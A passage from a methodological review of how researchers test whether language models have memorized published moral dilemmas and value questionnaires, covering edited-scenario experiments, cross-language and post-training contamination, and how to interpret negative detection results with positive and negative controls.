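| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in 14% of its replies to the original prompt and in 100% when the prompt described the dilemma. In 69% of its replies to the original, it refused or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich attributes these replies to the request for personal advice ("Should I"), which may trigger the model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that described the dilemma also included "Should I pull the lever?" When the prompt named the problem and used "Should *you* pull the lever?", GPT-4o hardly ever avoided the question but still said no in 59% of cases.

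The original prompt contained no numbers, but GPT-4o's yes answers stated that one person would die, so the model had clearly learned the dilemma in training. It had presumably also learned that most people would pull the lever, yet it rarely recommended pulling it when the prompt only named the problem and asked for advice.

Negating the question reverses what "yes" means, and both reasoning models adjusted their answers accordingly. GPT-4o mini had said yes to pulling the lever every time, but when asked the negated question, it chose "Yes, don't pull the lever" in 91% of cases. A memorized "yes" to the trolley problem would explain this, but so would difficulty with negation. A general preference for "yes" is a less likely explanation, because the model said no to pushing the man off the footbridge in at least 93% of its answers to three of the four footbridge prompts.

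The footbridge case could serve as an edit of the switch case that changes its meaning, since the one person dies in a different way. When the prompt described the scenarios, GPT-4o always pulled the lever and never pushed the man. It may have been responding to how the person dies. But the footbridge case is also famous, and most people oppose pushing, so a model that had memorized the usual answer to each case would give the same answers.

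*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation, though it uses more variants. It tested 14 models on 27 scenarios from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a public collection with over 100 million votes. Every model pulled the lever in the original dilemma and in a variant where pulling it would kill four people rather than the original one. None pulled it in a variant involving a bribe, so the models don't recommend pulling whenever a trolley appears. But the variants are online, and the models may have learned answers to them too.

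Researchers also have to decide in advance whether a detail should change the answer. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), the model produced almost the same sentence in favor of pulling the lever whether the one person on the side track was a child, an elderly person or a convicted criminal. This looks like a template in which only the description of the person changes, but many people would say that age and criminal record shouldn't affect the decision, and on that view the model was right to give the same answer.

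Timing can distort these comparisons too. Himmelreich ran the original prompt on the same version of GPT-4o twice, nine days apart, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%. If a researcher had tested the original wording on the first date and an edited one on the second, the drop would have looked like an effect of the edit. Alternating the two wordings within a single session is safer.

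### Small edits that reverse the meaning

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of testing models by changing a scenario's meaning. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 published moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. Schröder and colleagues selected 30 of these scenarios and wrote a second version of each, changing the meaning with a small edit, sometimes of a single letter.

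The human raters were 374 people recruited online who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the edited scenarios from -4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Both people and models were told that strange wording was not a mistake. The models also received some example scenarios with ratings.

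Some of the edits had almost no effect on GPT-4o mini:

| Original | Edit | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "shame" becomes "shave" | -2.94 to 0.48 | -3.90 to -3.82 |
| Closing an elevator door before an elderly neighbor gets in | "neighbor" becomes "mosquito" | -2.36 to 1.22 | -3.47 to -3.28 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to -1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
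| Setting traps to kill stray cats | "stray cats" becomes "rats" | -2.78 to 1.24 | -3.96 to -1.59 |

Over all 30 scenarios, the results were:

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, edited | Average size of the change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
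| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The correlations exaggerate the contrast somewhat. People rated every original scenario as clearly good or bad, with no average rating between -1.9 and 2.3, so a model could get a correlation close to 1 just by telling good from bad. Most edited scenarios fell nearer the middle of the scale, where a high correlation is harder to achieve. The last column is better evidence. It shows that the edits moved people's ratings about five times as far as GPT-4o mini's and nearly twice as far as Llama's.

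Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize from similar wording rather than from similar meaning. They suspect that the original scenarios, or text much like them, are common in training data. If so, the models' memory doesn't seem to depend on the exact published sentences, because the researchers had already lightly reworded the originals to fit a common format ("Person X lashed his pony...") and the models still agreed with people almost perfectly.

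The experiment can't distinguish memorization from careless reading. A model that overlooks the difference between "shame" and "shave" might overlook it just as easily in an unpublished scenario. The researchers would have needed pairs of new scenarios that differ by equally small edits to check this.

The result also doesn't hold for every model or every kind of edit. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. They added details that tend to make people more willing to break the rule, for example by turning anonymous hostages into the reader's family. Nearly all the models also became more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a small survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the average shifts were between 8 and 12 points.

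Sauter and Schirmer asked each question in three formats and with the options in both orders, which averages out much of the prompt sensitivity. Their dilemmas come from a dataset published in 2023, so many of the models could have trained on them, yet the models evidently still responded to the changes. However, the dilemmas were deliberately ambiguous, so answers could change more easily than in Schröder's clear-cut scenarios. Every added detail also favored breaking the rule, so a model that just follows the emphasis of the prompt would shift in the same direction. Models and people often shifted on different dilemmas. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rank correlation with the human shifts was between 0.09 and 0.40, depending on the type of detail.

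### Published and newly written cases

Researchers can write new cases instead of editing published ones. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people on 12 short cases from four published datasets, and then on 12 new cases based on an unpublished collection of stories. Models and people listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would be useful. Almost 600 assessors in each experiment then compared pairs of responses, choosing the better one on each of these five points.

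On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any point. The results imply that assessors would prefer GPT-4o's response to the human one for identifying relevant features about 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 53%. On the new cases, Claude's figure fell to 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than people, and GPT-4o no longer had a significant advantage.

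Memory of the published cases could produce such a reversal, and Kilov and colleagues list contamination as a limitation of their first experiment. But they changed several other things at the same time:

- They removed morally loaded language from the new cases and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant details.
- They had GPT-4o, one of the models under test, make these changes.
- They collected new human responses, so the models faced a different standard of comparison.
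- Most assessors lived in the United States or Canada in the first experiment and in the United Kingdom in the second.

Kilov and colleagues mainly blame the irrelevant details for the models' weaker performance, and the results fit that explanation quite well. The models fell behind people only in picking out and weighting the relevant features, the tasks that irrelevant details should hurt most. They did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions. If the models had lost the benefit of memorized verdicts and arguments, their conclusions might have suffered too.

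Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding irrelevant details to some of the published cases and leaving some of the new ones plain. If the models did badly on every case with irrelevant details, old or new, memorization would not be needed to explain the results. If they did badly on the new cases even without those details, memorization would become more likely.

### Connecting a changed answer to memory

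Altered items can show whether familiarity affects an answer, but they are weak evidence of what the training data contained. A model that condemns shaving an elder may have been trained on the published scenario, on news stories about people humiliated in this way, or on neither. Its answer may also come from chat tuning, which could produce a stock answer even if no training text contained the dilemma.

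None of the experiments on the trolley problem or on Schröder's scenarios checked whether the models could recite the items. The riddle study did, and found that models were less likely to solve the altered version of a riddle they could recite well. The same analysis would work for dilemmas:

1. Choose a set of published dilemmas and write new ones that match them in length, style and difficulty.
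2. Write one surface edit and one meaning edit for each. Have people answer all versions, to confirm that only the meaning edits change their judgment and that they notice the edits equally often in old and new dilemmas.
3. Give the model every version several times in one session, with the options in both orders.
4. Run a completion test on the published dilemmas.

Suppose a model changes its answer after 18 of 20 edits that alter the meaning of new dilemmas, but after only 8 of 20 such edits to published ones. Careless reading and a fixed preference for one option should affect both sets equally, so neither would explain the gap. If the model ignored the edits mostly in dilemmas it could recite, the most likely cause would be memory of those texts. If it ignored them just as often in dilemmas it couldn't recite, it would be more likely that the model had learned the usual answers than that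 it was relying on memorized wording.

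## What a negative test result means

Suppose a test for exposure finds nothing. How much this should change a researcher's mind depends on how likely exposure was beforehand and on how many exposed items the test misses. Take a famous item with an assumed 95% chance of having been in the training text, and a test with the sensitivity of 30% and specificity of 95% used earlier as an example. By Bayes' rule, the chance of exposure after a negative result is

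(0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.665 / 0.7125 = 0.93.

The result lowers the chance from 95% to 93%. A second negative from an independent test would lower it to 91%, and it would take ten independent negatives to bring it below 50%. Real tests are not independent, because the same cause often makes several of them miss an item. For example, a model that refuses to recite a questionnaire by item number will probably also refuse to continue it from a prefix, so the second refusal adds almost no evidence.

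The same calculation gives different results for newly written items:

| Item | Chance of exposure beforehand | After one negative | After two independent negatives | After one negative from a test with 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous item | 95% | 93% | 91% | 67% |
| New item, posted online before the model's training | 50% | 42% | 35% | 10% |
| New item, kept offline | 2% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

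A researcher can be confident that the model hasn't trained on the item kept offline, but almost all of that confidence comes from having kept it offline. A negative result is most useful for the item in the middle row, and only if the test is sensitive. Even with a sensitive test, the last column is probably optimistic for that item, because a new item would have few copies online and tests detect rare texts less often than common ones.

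Some tests have a sensitivity below 30%. Min-K% detected only 17% of WikiMIA's members at the same 95% specificity, and at that sensitivity the famous item would still have a 94% chance of exposure after a negative result. Specificity hardly affects this chance. With 30% sensitivity, raising specificity from 95% to 99% leaves it at 93%.

Researchers usually set cutoffs that keep false positives rare, at the expense of more false negatives. Cooper and colleagues explain that the field makes this tradeoff because it considers claiming too much memorization worse than claiming too little. That makes sense for someone accusing a developer of copying a book. For a researcher who wants to show that a value questionnaire is uncontaminated, false negatives are the greater concern, so they should consider a looser cutoff. If it raised sensitivity to 60% and lowered specificity to 70%, one negative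 would reduce the 95% to just under 92%, nearly as much as two independent negatives at the strict cutoff.

### Refusals and prompts that fail to cue the text

A refusal is the easiest false negative to notice. It doesn't show whether the model could have recited the item. In Han's survey, some models refused nearly every request for certain questionnaires.

A reply of "I don't know" is harder to interpret. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė take it to mean that the model has correctly recognized that it can't recall the item. That may often be true, but developers also train chat models to admit ignorance instead of making things up. A model might therefore give this reply, yet produce the right words if pressed for a best guess.

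A model that complies with the request can also fail the test because the prompt doesn't elicit the text it memorized. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) points out that asking for a dataset's contents by name works only if the model learned to associate the name with the contents. A model trained on dozens of web quizzes that print the BFI's phrases without its title or numbering might have memorized the phrases but be unable to identify item 17. Short prefixes can also fail to elicit memorized text, as with the riddle that begins "What do you".

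Changing the prompt helps, but no single prompt is conclusive. Cooper's group notes that failing to find memorization with one procedure does not show what another would find.

### Exposure in another language

The PVQ exists in 36 language versions, and people discuss the trolley problem in many languages. A model could therefore learn an item from a translation without memorizing the English wording that a researcher tests.

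Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this situation in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. They translated the test questions of three multiple-choice benchmarks into seven languages, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B and of Qwen1.5 7B on each translation of each benchmark. After each copy had gone through its questions 36 times, they tested it on the original English questions.

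On MMLU, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish version and to 79.9% after the Italian one, but only to 65.3% after the German one. Training on the English questions themselves raised it to 98.0%. On MathQA, a set of math problems, the French version raised accuracy from 42.0% to 95.1%, but most of the answer options there are numbers, which look the same in French and English. MMLU is therefore better evidence that the content carried over from one language to another. Results on the third benchmark were mixed, and accuracy fell for some languages, possibly because the translations were poor.

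Yao and colleagues then applied three contamination tests:

- The order test developed by Oren's group flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations. About two should have been flagged by chance alone.
- A test that hides one answer option and asks the model to restore it gave very low scores for nearly every model.
- A test that shows only the question and checks whether the model goes on to write out the answer options gave a score of 10% for the original Llama 3 on MMLU, 73% after training on the English questions and 2% after training on the Spanish ones.

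The model trained on Spanish questions looked less contaminated than a model with no extra training, even though its accuracy was 17 points higher.

The order test flagged only two of the six models trained directly on the English test questions, even though each had gone through them 36 times. In the hidden-option test on MMLU, Llama 3 restored fewer options after this training (4.8%) than before (8.2%). Under these conditions, the two tests could hardly detect any kind of contamination, so their failure on the translations shows little about translation. Only the third test, which clearly detected training on the English MMLU questions, supports the conclusion that translation hides contamination.

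Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, ran a similar experiment with Arabic and four models of one to seven billion parameters. They trained each model on ordinary English practice questions plus none, 10%, 50% or all of the translated MMLU test questions. The table compares the models trained on none and all of the translations:

| Model | English accuracy, no translations | English accuracy, all translations | AUC of Min-K%++, all translations |
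|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 0.34 |

Accuracy rose in all four models, but Min-K%++ never did better than chance. Abbas and colleagues also hid a wrong answer option, as in TS-Guessing, and shuffled the others. Only Llama showed a strong sign of memorization. After training on half the translations, it gave the hidden option's original position in 64% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, but it almost never reproduced the option's text.

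Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that models that received more translations also received more training overall, so some of the accuracy gains could come from extra practice with the question format. Gemma's result is especially hard to interpret because its accuracy without translations was below the 25% expected from guessing.

Abbas and colleagues propose another test for contamination, which checks whether a model gives the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. Agreement rose with exposure in most cases, from 27% to 85% for Gemma. But Gemma answered only 28% of the English questions correctly, so most of the agreement must have been on wrong answers. A habit of choosing the same letter would also produce such agreement. Mistral's accuracy rose most, but its answers barely became more consistent. The method would be even harder to use with value questionnaires, since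 a model with stable values should also give the same answer in every language.

*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) found that a model that has memorized a translation benchmark's sentences in the target language scores better when translating into that language from many source languages.

All of these experiments used ability tests, and Yao's 36 training passes are far more than a questionnaire would normally get. The experiments show that memorization can carry over from one language to another without being detected by tests in English, but they don't show how often this happens with value items.

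### Paraphrases and commentary

Training a model on a paraphrase does little to lower its token loss on the original text, as the experiment with rewritten news passages showed. Fu's group cites two studies with similar results for many probability-based tests. The group also notes that developers sometimes train a model on text that a second model wrote, and this text may resemble the second model's training data. A model could learn the usual verdict on the footbridge case this way without training on anything a person wrote about it.

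For dilemmas, commentary may matter more than paraphrase, because a model can learn the usual verdict from essays that never retell the case. A completion test on Thomson's text would then correctly show that the model hasn't memorized it. The result would be a false negative only if the researcher took it to mean that the model had no prior knowledge of the dilemma.

### Training after the exposure

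Further training can hide the signs of contamination without removing its effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on half the questions from six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with answers written by a stronger model. They kept the other half out of training for comparison. The model's average accuracy was 8.8 percentage points higher than after the same training without the benchmark questions.

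They then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to make the better ones more probable. The questions in this stage came from other sources. Mean loss separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.75 before this stage and 0.61 after it, while LiRA's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.80. With longer training, the simpler scores fell close to chance.

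The effect on accuracy mostly remained after reinforcement learning. The contaminated model scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that went through the same two stages without any benchmark questions.

Wang and colleagues traced the concealment to *clipping*, a rule that cancels any update that would change a token's probability by more than a set proportion. By their analysis, clipping lets the model gain more confidence on questions it hasn't trained on than on those it has, which narrows the gap the tests rely on. When they removed clipping, the AUC of mean loss stayed at 0.73. Ordinary further training on clean examples didn't hide the contamination either. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, also consider token probabilities unreliable after reinforcement learning, because it rewards whole answers rather than the prediction of each token. They instead look for contamination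 in the model's internal representations, which requires access to the model itself.

In a second experiment, Wang's group took models that already reasoned step by step and trained them on benchmark questions as the last stage of training. One eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, but most tests for memorization did about as well as guessing, apparently because the model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never trained on. Schelb's group suspects that companies train their models on particular questionnaires. If a company did so late in training, with written-out reasoning, the usual tests might well miss it.

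Testing a base model can create the opposite problem, because contamination that no longer raises its scores may raise them again after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) inserted five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test near the start of 25 billion tokens of additional training. Scores rose sharply, then fell until the contaminated models were about level with clean ones, as in earlier experiments on forgetting. The researchers then trained both on clean practice problems for the same tests, and the contaminated models pulled ahead again, by more than two percentage points in nearly every comparison. The gaps were small, and the reported error margins don't cover differences between training runs, but the direction was consistent across the two model families.

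Which training stage a researcher should test depends on the question. A base model is more likely to recite memorized wording, because chat tuning can suppress recitation. But to find out whether memorization affects the answers, the researcher has to test the finished model that gave them, since an effect that doesn't show in the base model may appear after tuning.

### The assumptions behind the tests

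Every contamination test assumes that training on a text leaves a particular kind of trace. Fu's group reviewed 50 papers, identified eight such assumptions and checked which had failed in earlier studies. They also tested three of the eight themselves, including one that had already failed elsewhere.

| Assumption | Test that relies on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts are more probable than other texts | Mean loss, Min-K% | Failed in earlier studies and in their own test |
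| A training text is much more probable than an altered copy | Comparison with edited or shuffled versions | Failed in earlier studies |
| A training text is much more probable than it is under a model that didn't train on it | Loss relative to a reference model | Failed in earlier studies |
| The model can reproduce a training text word for word | Completion test | Failed in their own test |
| The model can restore a key detail of a training text | Masked keywords, hidden answer options | Not tested |
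| The model's continuations of a training text vary less | Comparison of repeated samples | Failed in their own test |
| A dataset's name is enough to elicit its contents | Recall by questionnaire name | Failed in an earlier study |
| The model does much better on the original than on an altered version | Rewording | Not tested |

The paper's own tests used up to 1,000 texts from a model's training data and up to 1,000 from the matching held-out data. On text from the first stage of training, the average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, even for the collections with the best results.

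Results on fine-tuning data varied widely. On one medical dataset, loss over the first 200 tokens identified training texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Loss over the first 50 tokens had an AUC of only 0.63. Fu and colleagues explain that each text began with an instruction, which the model didn't learn to predict. On the same texts, a measure of word-for-word memory did no better than chance, with an AUC between 0.41 and 0.49. A researcher who used only that measure would have found no sign that the model had been trained on these texts.

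A test can still be useful when one of its assumptions fails. Completion tests, for example, have identified plenty of memorized text. But the failures show that a test's sensitivity can range from almost zero to almost 100% depending on the model, the text and the stage of training, so nobody can interpret a negative result without knowing how sensitive the test is in that case.

The methods that suit value items best, masked keywords and rewording, rely on the two assumptions that Fu's group left untested. Other experiments suggest that both assumptions can also fail. Yao's hidden-option test missed models trained directly on the English questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared scores on the contaminated mathematics test with scores on an edited version of it. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models scored higher than clean ones on both versions, though by less on the edited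 one. Comparing original and reworded items would therefore miss the part of the effect that carries over to the reworded items.

### Three different negative claims

When a test finds nothing, a researcher might conclude any of the following:

- The item was not in the training data.
- The model has not memorized the item word for word.
- Memory of the item did not affect the model's answers.

The first claim is the hardest to support for a famous item, as the opening calculation shows. If the developer has published the training text, searching it for the item and close variants can support the claim. For other models, the only good evidence is that the item didn't exist, or wasn't public, when training ended.

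A completion test is relevant to the second claim, but only for the prompts and number of attempts used. If a model never recites an item in *n* sampled attempts with the same prompt, its chance of reciting it on any one attempt is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 100 attempts, that limit is about 3%. The model may still assign the text a far higher probability than it would to unfamiliar prose, as Llama 3.1 did with much of *The Da Vinci Code*.

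Recall tests can't establish the third claim. Yao's Spanish-trained model showed no sign of having memorized the English questions but answered many more of them correctly. To support this claim, a researcher would have to show that the model's answers differ little between familiar and matched new items, or between original and edited ones.

A claim that memorization has only a small effect needs a number for how large the effect could be. Suppose a model changes its answer after 16 of 20 edits that change the meaning of published dilemmas, and after 16 of 20 such edits to new ones. The difference is zero, but its 95% margin is about ±25 percentage points. Memory could have made the model considerably less responsive to edits of the published dilemmas, and the experiment would probably have missed it. With 200 dilemmas in each group, the margin would be about ±8 points.

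### Rare recall in the Lithuanian study

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė concluded from their recall test that word-for-word memorization doesn't explain why some models imitated Lithuanian employees better than others. They list the items' public availability as a limitation and don't claim that the questionnaires were absent from the training data.

Their conclusion is better supported because they tested 64 items rather than one. Suppose a model had memorized all 64, and the prompts had a 30% chance of getting it to recite each one. It would recite about 19 on average, and the chance of it reciting three or fewer, as every model did, would be less than one in a million. The top-ranked model, MiniMax M3, recited at most one, so its high score probably didn't come from memory of the published Lithuanian sentences.

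This calculation assumes that the prompts have a 30% chance of eliciting each memorized item and that items fail independently. If the chance were only 10%, a model that had memorized all 64 items would still recite three or fewer about 11% of the time. Failures would not be independent if the model tended to reply "I don't know", which would suppress all 64 items at once. Running the same prompts on a Lithuanian text that the models have almost certainly memorized, such as the national anthem, would help show whether the test could have detected memorization.

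The paper's claim that English-language training gives a model no way to exploit the published structure of these questionnaires is too strong. Three of them are international and were developed in English or Dutch, and the cross-language experiments show that training in one language can affect answers in another even when recall tests find nothing. The paper partly concedes this elsewhere.

But another of their results is evidence against one form of this explanation, that the models answered from the scoring key. A model that did so should keep the subscales of a questionnaire clearly apart. In the models' answers, however, an average of 67% of the pairs of subscales failed a standard check of whether they measure different things, compared with 33% in the human data. The models seem to have responded more to a general impression of each employee than to the structure of the questionnaires.

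Recall was rare and unrelated to the outcome, which is a reasonable argument against word-for-word memory as the explanation. The models could still have known the English items, the theory behind them or the usual findings.

### What to report with a negative result

The most useful addition to a negative result is a *positive control*, a text the model has almost certainly memorized. If the test can't detect that text, its failure to detect a questionnaire item means very little. Yao's results are an example, since the models trained directly on English show which of the three tests could have detected anything.

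Positive controls should resemble the items in length, language and format. Good first choices are famous opening lines for one-sentence items and well-known riddles for dilemmas. But a test that detects memorization of the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* may miss a questionnaire that is a thousand times less common, so the controls should range from very famous texts to fairly obscure ones. For an open model, the researcher can look up how often each control occurs in the training text.

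Researchers should estimate the test's detection rate from the positive controls and report it with its uncertainty. If the test detects 27 of 30 positive controls, the rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 98%. If it detects 9 of 30, the rate is 30%, with an interval of about 15% to 49%, and a negative result on the questionnaire is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

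New texts serve as *negative controls*, which show how often the test gives false alarms. Every passage in them has to be new. Cooper's group used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent novel, as a control for *The Hunger Games* and found that it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The model had memorized those lines, so leaving them in would have raised the cutoff for detecting memorization and hidden weaker signs that the model had memorized passages from the older book. A new dilemma that borrows a stock sentence about a runaway trolley would cause the same problem.

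Researchers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Suppose a researcher asks a model for 100 items, and it refuses 60 times, gives 38 wrong answers and recites two items correctly. Reporting "2% recall" would treat every refusal as a failure to remember. Reporting two correct answers out of 40, with 60 items untested, would be clearer. The researcher should also count "I don't know" answers separately, and repeat those requests with an instruction to guess.

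Several prompts detect memorization better than one, particularly if they fail for different reasons. Asking for item 12 and then for item 13 repeats the same weakness. Asking for an item by number, giving its opening words, giving the preceding item and masking a keyword have partly different weaknesses, and testing a version in another language adds a further check. The results are still not independent, so the researcher should run the whole set of prompts on the controls and report one detection rate for the combination.

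A report on the Big Five Inventory might read: "Across four prompts, the model recited none of the 44 items and refused 5% of requests. With the same prompts, it recited 24 of 30 familiar sentences of similar length and none of 30 new ones. We did not test whether knowledge of the questionnaire affected the model's answers."
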